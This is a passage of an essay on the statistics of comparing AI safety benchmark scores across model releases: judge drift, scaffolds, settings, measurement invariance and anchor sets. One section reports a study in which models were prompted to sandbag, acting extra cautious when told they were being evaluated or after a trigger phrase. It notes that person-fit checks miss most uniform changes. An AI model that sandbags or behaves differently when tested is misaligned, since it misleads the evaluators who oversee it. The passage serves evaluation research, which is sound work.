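Averaged over the two kinds of prompt, the estimated change in log-odds is +0.72 for Claude and −0.61 for Pixtral, both around three times this figure. The changes for GPT (+0.36) and Qwen (−0.34) are about one and a half times it, so luck in recruiting the panels could explain them. These estimates are rough because the software did not fully converge. The calculation does not cover systematic differences between the panels, such as different training for the second.

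A uniformly stricter panel would shift all four families' scores in the same direction, so it cannot explain why attack success rose for two and fell for the other two. The finding that Claude got worse relative to Pixtral is therefore fairly secure, unless the second panel was stricter about the kinds of answer Claude gives. Ford and colleagues could have checked this by mixing a few hundred of the earlier answers in with those the second panel rated. Testing organisations do this with essays, adding old scripts to a new marking session to see whether the markers have become harsher.

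### The 1986 reading results

Test conditions can matter as much as marking. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, reported that reading scores for 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds had dropped sharply since 1984. Specialists doubted that reading could have declined so much in two years. The comparison used the same reading questions, but the testers had changed the question order, the other subjects in the booklets, the timing and the way pupils recorded their answers.

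In 1988 the testers gave some randomly chosen pupils the 1984 booklets and procedures, and others the 1986 ones. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick reported in 1990 that the changes in the test accounted for much of the apparent decline. None of the changes had seemed important beforehand. Beaton's often-repeated advice was to keep the measure the same when measuring change.

An AI evaluator can copy the 1988 experiment cheaply by running the same weights under the old and new conditions.

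### Scaffolds, answer formats and instructions

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran such an experiment on scaffolds, the software that wraps a model and turns one request into a series of model calls. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 records collected.

With direct calls, 75.9% of responses were safe. A scaffold that lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop lowered this rate by 0.8 points, as did one that adds a critic. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call and combines the results.

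Three of the benchmarks were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the separate calls contained a different question. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of two benchmarks, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from the changed questions.

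The average also hides opposite effects on different models. On questions that test whether a model merely agrees with the user's opinions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who changes the scaffold between two releases therefore can't correct for the change by subtracting an average effect, and has to run both releases under both scaffolds.

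Changing the answer format can reverse a ranking. On matched questions of this kind, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models answered freely. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model scored the free-form ones, so the format and the scoring may both have contributed to the reversal.

Extra instructions can also lower a safety score. Gringras varied how forcefully the instruction to look for bias was worded in a review step, while keeping the number of calls the same. The strongest wording lowered accuracy on BBQ, the stereotype test, in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. With that wording, models tended to say that the answer was impossible to determine even when the passage contained it. Adding a similar line to a system prompt could therefore lower a model's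 score on a bias test by making the model more cautious.

### Settings, missing answers and serving

A new system prompt or setting may really change how safe a model is for its users, but it would be a mistake to credit that change to training. Latif and colleagues switched thinking mode on and off in Qwen3 models of four sizes without changing the weights. The share of unsafe final answers was higher with thinking on at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the smallest increase could be due to chance. If a developer made thinking the default in its next release, the suite would show a decline in safety even if the weights were identical.

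The rule for missing answers can matter more than any of these settings. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the 1,200 prompts in one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Across all the prompts, the unsafe rate is 11.7% if missing answers count as safe and about 48% if they count as failures. A longer output limit might let such a model finish more of its answers, and the rule would then determine whether the unsafe rate rose or fell.

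Latif and colleagues also ran the same trained models twice, with matching recorded settings and no random choice of words. One model's unsafe rate was still 3.0 points above the baseline in the first run and 5.5 points below it in the second. They based their main comparison on eight sampled answers per prompt instead. How an evaluator combines several answers also affects the score. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being unsafe, a prompt passes 98% of the time when scored on one answer, but only 82% of the time when all ten answers must be safe.

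Errors in reading a model's output can shift scores by more than most differences between releases. A faulty text pattern once gave Gringras a false gap of 48 points on a factual test. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the project, describes how government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore got different scores for the same model on the same mathematics test, and traced the difference to output limits and how each extracted the answers.

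The service that runs the model can also affect its score. Gringras accessed Gemini 3 Pro through three services. On multiple-choice questions, 3.0% of the model's answers were unreadable through one service, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), compared with 0.6% through each of the other two. Gringras counted unreadable answers as wrong, so switching services could have lowered the model's score by up to 2.4 percentage points.

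A service can also run the wrong model. All 2,000 of the study's Gemini records on agreeing with the user turned out to come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier post had included a Gemini score of 6.0% on this test and an average of 29.2% for direct calls, which rises to 33.8% without those records. An evaluator can catch a substitution like this only by recording which model produced each answer.

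## What invariance tests can and cannot establish

Suppose an evaluator keeps the judge and test conditions the same, collects answers from enough older and newer models, and tests the suite for measurement invariance. The developer wants to know whether the newer version has a stronger tendency to decline harmful requests, but can't determine this from the result, whether or not the test rejects invariance.

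### When a test rejects invariance

A rejection of invariance means that some items shifted relative to others by more than chance would explain. It doesn't show which items shifted, or whether the cause was a leak, a new refusal policy or better comprehension.

Intelligence testing is a well-known human case. Average scores rose for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and researchers have long argued about what the rise means. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues compared earlier and later cohorts on five tests. If a test is invariant across cohorts, higher scores reflect gains in the underlying abilities. Invariance failed, so gains in those abilities cannot explain all of the rise in scores.

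A Norwegian test is even closer to a fixed suite of prompts. Since 1954 the Norwegian armed forces have given each year's cohort of men the same test of figure puzzles, word similarities and mathematics. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that scores rose until 1993 mainly because of the figure puzzles, and later fell mainly because of the word similarities and mathematics. They could not attribute either trend to the general ability that the three parts share. An analyst who saw only the total scores would have reported that general ability rose and then fell.

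The men may really have become better at figure puzzles. Similarly, a release may refuse more cybercrime requests and treat all other requests as before. After a rejection, the developer should look at each kind of prompt separately before concluding that the suite is faulty.

Some tests reject invariance because the answer scale has a top and a bottom. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-invariance?* that this is a main source of non-invariance in international surveys. When a country's average is close to the end of the scale, its people's answers have little room to vary. The items then correlate differently than in other countries, even if everyone understands them in the same way.

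Safety suites also have this problem, because new releases often score close to 100%. In the two-parameter model, the slope of an item's curve is aP(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of passing it. The slope is 0.25a at P = 0.5 and 0.0475a at P = 0.95. A linear factor analysis would therefore find a loading about a fifth as large in models that pass the item 95% of the time as in models that pass it half the time, even though a and the item's difficulty, b, are the same for both. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for categorical answers already deal with this. Item response theory deals with it for items scored 0 or 1, so it is a better choice than a linear model when scores are near the ceiling.

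A rejection also gives little information about the size of the problem. Suppose 10 of the 400 prompts leaked, and their chance of a safe response rose from 85% to 100%. With enough data the test would reject invariance, but the leak would have added less than half a percentage point to the score.

### When a test finds no drift

A test may fail to reject invariance only because the evaluator had too little data. In the earlier example with forty models, the test was not significant for a prompt with a DIF of 3.0 on the ETS scale. The 95% interval for that prompt runs from about −0.4 to 6.5, so the data are compatible with both no drift and very large drift.

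Yuan and Chan (2016) object to the usual sequence of invariance tests for this reason. Each test assumes that the model before it was nearly correct, but a non-significant result is poor evidence of that. They propose *equivalence testing*, in which the evaluator first decides how much misfit is tolerable and then accepts invariance only if the data show that the misfit is smaller.

For two releases, the evaluator can apply the same idea to the gap between the improvement on old prompts and the improvement on fresh ones. Suppose the developer decides before the test that up to 2 points of drift would be acceptable in a 7-point improvement. The old prompts pass if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

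With 400 old prompts, 400 fresh ones and one answer to each, the standard error of the gap was about 3.3 points. Even if the estimated gap were zero, the interval would run from −5.4 to +5.4. An ordinary test would show no significant drift, while the equivalence test would correctly show that the evidence is too weak. For an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when there is no drift, the evaluator needs a standard error of about 0.7 points, which takes more than 20 times as many prompts. Sampling each prompt repeatedly takes less work than writing new prompts, but it reduces only the noise in the answers, not the chance variation in which prompts were written.

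The tolerance should come from the decision that depends on the score. If a release needs 90% to go ahead and the newer version scores 92%, drift of more than 2 points could change the decision. The developer has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, since almost any suite can pass if the tolerance is wide enough.

### What a pass leaves open

An invariance test can also pass a clearly unsound comparison. The European Social Survey normally interviews people in person, but during the Covid-19 pandemic nine of the 31 countries in its tenth round let people fill in the questionnaire themselves. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, used this change to check whether the test would detect a known problem.

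In the nine countries that did not use interviewers in that round, reported trust in other people and in politics was much lower than in the rounds before and after. Countries that kept their interviewers did not show this drop. People probably give more socially desirable answers to an interviewer, so the two groups of countries were not comparable in that round. The invariance test looked for model parameters that differed between countries and gave these results for the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds.

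| Kind of trust | Round 9 | Round 10 (some without interviewers) | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social trust, parameters that differed | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Political trust, parameters that differed | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

The test showed the countries as most comparable in the round when they were actually least comparable. This is probably because removing the interviewer lowered the answers to all the trust questions by similar amounts, so no single question stood out. The test would also fail to detect a system prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything.

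Passing an invariance test also doesn't show that a suite measures safety rather than strictness, or that the score predicts behaviour in use. Invariance can even conflict with prediction. Sočan cites a theorem by the psychometrician Roger Millsap that measurement invariance and equal prediction can hold together only under narrow conditions.

For example, suppose two developers' models differ by 1 in average θ, the suite has a reliability of 0.8 for both groups, and models with the same θ give harmful answers at the same rate in use. If one model from each developer gets the same score, then by the earlier formula for equal scores, the expected θ is 0.2 higher for the model from the stricter group. That model should therefore cause fewer incidents than the other model, even though the suite is perfectly invariant.

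### Testing one respondent against a pool

Most invariance tests compare groups, but a developer usually has one new release. Person-fit statistics ask whether a single set of answers is plausible, given item parameters from a calibrated pool. A common one starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

ℓ = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for any other, and P is the probability that the response model gives at the version's estimated θ. Subtracting the expected value of ℓ and dividing by its standard deviation gives the statistic l_z. A strongly negative l_z means that the version passed and failed surprising items.

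A test might have 10 easy items with P = 0.9 and 10 hard ones with P = 0.1. If one release passes 9 easy items and 1 hard item, and another passes 7 easy items and 3 hard ones, both total 10 and so have the same θ under the Rasch model. But l_z is 0 for the first release and −3.0 for the second.

A release may have a low l_z because it memorised some hard prompts, because its developer changed the policy on one subject, or because the pool is too old to describe current models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need their own calibration.

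### Audits with prompted changes

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit on models whose behaviour they had deliberately changed. They used a system prompt to tell the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They call the result *sandbagging*, a term for deliberately misrepresenting one's abilities in a test. Some models received the instruction for every prompt, some only for the kind of harm they handled worst, and some only for prompts containing a trigger phrase. Some versions of the instruction were plain, while others gave the model a persona or offered an incentive.

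The suite consisted of 196 direct requests from HarmBench. The auditor had no earlier answers from the suspect model. The auditor flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or less, a threshold that also flags 10% of 171 ordinary models.

| When the model was extra cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its weakest kind of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
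| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| On every prompt | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person fit detected nearly all the selective changes. With plain or persona wording, it flagged 4 of 21 uniform changes, not many more than the 2 or so it would flag among as many ordinary models. The incentive wording was easier to detect, perhaps because it affected some prompts more than others.

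To catch uniform changes, the researchers estimated θ again from 40 items and compared it with the same model's earlier estimate. This check flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each type. Using both can raise the false-alarm rate above 10%, since that figure is for the person-fit check alone.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried to recognise models from their individual answers, which they call a *response fingerprint*. Two models can have the same θ on every benchmark and still behave differently. A 40-item test failed to separate 41 of 8,911 model pairs on any benchmark, and 24 of these 41 were snapshots or sizes of one vendor's models. The 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of that disagreement is noise, but the result suggests that two releases with equal scores may fail on different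 requests.

The fingerprint test covered 16 *endpoints*, the addresses where providers serve models, with 500 items each. The endpoints served 14 distinct models, and the test identified 13 of them. It also correctly did not distinguish between two catalogue entries that seemed to be the same model.

How much disagreement is suspicious depends on the judge. When endpoints answered the same items again, the median share of verdicts that changed was 2.8% with a classifier as judge and 25% with the text-similarity measure used for TruthfulQA. For one endpoint, the TruthfulQA verdicts differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. The researchers expected resampling to change only 2.0%, so they concluded that the model's behaviour had changed. That is plausible, but the evidence looks much weaker when 33.6% is compared with the 25% median.

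The researchers note that matching answers show an endpoint still behaves like the earlier model, not that it runs the same weights. They also note that a change caused by a prompt may be easier to catch than one caused by training, and that their experiments don't show whether the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

Uniform changes are also a problem for a developer comparing releases. If a new release is more cautious on every test prompt but not in use, its answers look exactly like those of a version with a higher trait level. The effect can be large. The instruction to be cautious on every prompt raised θ by a median of 1.69, more than twice the rise of 0.71 in the 400-prompt example. On 400 equally difficult Rasch items, a rise of 1.69 would lift a score of 85% to about 97%. The check against earlier estimates flagged most runs with this instruction because the auditor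 knew that the model was supposed to be the same, which made any large change in θ suspicious. A new release is supposed to be different, so a large change is not suspicious in itself.

### How much invariance a comparison needs

Researchers disagree about whether group comparisons need full invariance, or any at all. According to Sočan, William Meredith concluded in 1993 that comparing individuals requires strict invariance, because unequal residual variances affect people's chances of admission when it depends on a test.

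Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, defend a similar requirement for comparing the average trait of groups on items with only two possible scores. Their concern is clearest if each answer depends on an underlying continuous tendency that has to cross a threshold τ. The probability of a safe response is then

P(safe) = Φ((λθ − τ) / √ψ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, λ is the loading and ψ is the residual variance. With θ = 1, λ = 1 and τ = 0, the probability is 0.84 if ψ = 1 and 0.69 if ψ = 4. A more erratic version would therefore seem less strict, even though its trait, loading and threshold are all the same. In the two-parameter model, a and d already absorb the residual variance, so requiring both to be equal rules this out.

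Critics consider these standards too demanding for surveys. *The mismeasure of culture* traces the standards to concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals, and argues that they rarely suit comparisons between cultures. The statisticians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke deny that groups can be compared only if invariance holds. In a passage that Bratt quotes, they write that testing for invariance "should not replace the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence".

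An average can be meaningful even when its parts differ. A drug trial reports an average effect although patients respond differently, and a developer can report the average gain on 400 prompts even if scores rose more on some prompts than on others. Critics also object to *partial invariance*, in which the analyst lets the drifting items have separate parameters and compares groups on the rest. Removing an item's influence changes what the test measures. With three releases, the analyst may also end up comparing the first with the second on one set of items and the second with the third on another.

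Welzel and colleagues prefer to judge a measure by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts, and they find that non-invariance has little effect on those relations. Meuleman and colleagues answer that this check already assumes the scores are comparable. If a safety score tracks reported incidents equally well in two releases, this supports the score only if people detected and reported incidents in the same way for both. In their reply, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues maintain that non-invariance is an artefact of closed scales.

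Bratt found that across countries within one survey round, simple averages of the answers had correlations of at least 0.98 with scores from a model that allowed for non-invariance, so allowing for it made little difference. The two sets of scores also usually agreed within one country over time, which is closer to comparing a series of model releases. But for political trust, the correlation over time was only 0.90 in the United Kingdom and 0.79 in Belgium. The simple averages also had narrower intervals, which made differences between countries look more certain than they were.

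For successive releases, the stricter side has the better case. A developer deciding whether to release a model is making a high-stakes decision about an individual, and testers first wanted strict standards for decisions of that kind. Welzel and colleagues also rely on averaging over thousands of people to remove measurement error. Averaging repeated answers from one release reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of a memorised prompt, because memorisation affects every answer.

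The critics are right that an item shouldn't be removed just because it drifted. A larger gain on cybercrime items is part of what the developer wants to measure if the release has become better at refusing cybercrime requests in general, but not if it has memorised the items. The statistics are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### Evidence from outside the suite

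An evaluator who independently establishes either the rise in θ or the change in difficulty of even a few prompts can work out the other from the responses. Suppose the log-odds of a safe response rose by 0.71 on old prompts and by 0.40 on prompts the developer had kept sealed. If the sealed prompts are as difficult as before, θ rose by 0.40 and the old prompts became easier by 0.31.

Fresh or sealed prompts are the most practical source, but they don't help if the newer version recognises them as tests too.

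Incidents in deployment avoid that problem because they come from real use, but serious ones are rare. If the older version caused 20 in a million conversations and the newer one 10 in another million, the older version's rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3 times the newer one's, assuming the incidents are independent. A more capable release may also attract more people who want to misuse it, and a new monitoring system may catch incidents that the old one missed. A random sample of conversations from both versions, labelled by the same people, gives a fairer comparison, although privacy rules may limit it.

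Blind ratings by experts can show whether the judge's verdicts drifted, but not whether a prompt leaked, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model memorized the prompt. Experts can also choose the anchor prompts before the test by deciding which ones a change in training or policy should affect least. This keeps the choice independent of the results, though the experts may be wrong.

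Models with known changes are probably the most underused source of evidence. A developer could make three copies of the older version, train one to refuse a wide range of harmful requests outside the suite, train another on the suite's own prompts, and give the third a system prompt asking for caution. Running the suite and a set of sealed prompts on all three would show how much each change raises the score, and on which items. If the evaluator's test can't detect the copy trained on the suite, it would probably also miss a leak of the suite's prompts into the new release's training data. The comparison assumes that changing the old weights has the same effects as making a similar change while training the new ones.

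### Reporting a range of differences

Lai (2021) warns that a partial-invariance analysis removes bias only if it identifies the right items, and that flagging the wrong ones can add bias and variability. Using a single purified set of anchors hides this risk, so when outside evidence doesn't settle which items are sound, the developer can repeat the comparison with several sets.

Suppose that between two releases, the log-odds of a safe response rose by an average of 0.80 on the 160 published direct requests among the 400 prompts, 1.20 on the 80 published jailbreaks, 0.45 on the 100 requests within a longer context, and 0.25 on the 60 prompts that nobody outside the company has seen. Suppose also that individual prompts' gains have a standard deviation of 0.8.

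| Anchor set | Reason for choosing it | Anchors | Rise in θ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | The usual comparison | 400 | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.79 |
| All except jailbreaks | Purification removed the jailbreaks | 320 | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| Direct requests | Experts judged their meaning clearest | 160 | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| Unpublished prompts | They are least likely to have leaked | 60 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 |

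The developer could then report that θ rose on every anchor set, by between 0.25 and 0.80, which makes the direction of the change fairly certain but not its size. An increase in that range would raise a score of 85% to between 88% and 93% on equally difficult prompts that hadn't changed.

The range matters more here than the intervals because each interval treats the prompts as independent, although prompts of the same kind may well drift together. If we treat the four kinds of prompt as independent units, the standard error of their average gain is about 0.21, compared with 0.04 for 400 independent prompts. Large school surveys publish a similar figure, the *linking error*, for the uncertainty from the choice of common questions.

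The developer should choose the anchor sets before seeing the results and publish the reason for each. Otherwise it could keep adding sets until the range looked reassuring, or leave out an unfavorable one. Some sets also deserve more weight than others. If leaks are the main worry, the 0.25 from the unpublished prompts is the best estimate in the table, although it rests on only 60 items. But if those prompts had themselves become easier by just 0.25, the trait would not have risen at all. If any defensible set shows a fall, the developer has to explain what is wrong with that set before claiming an improvement.
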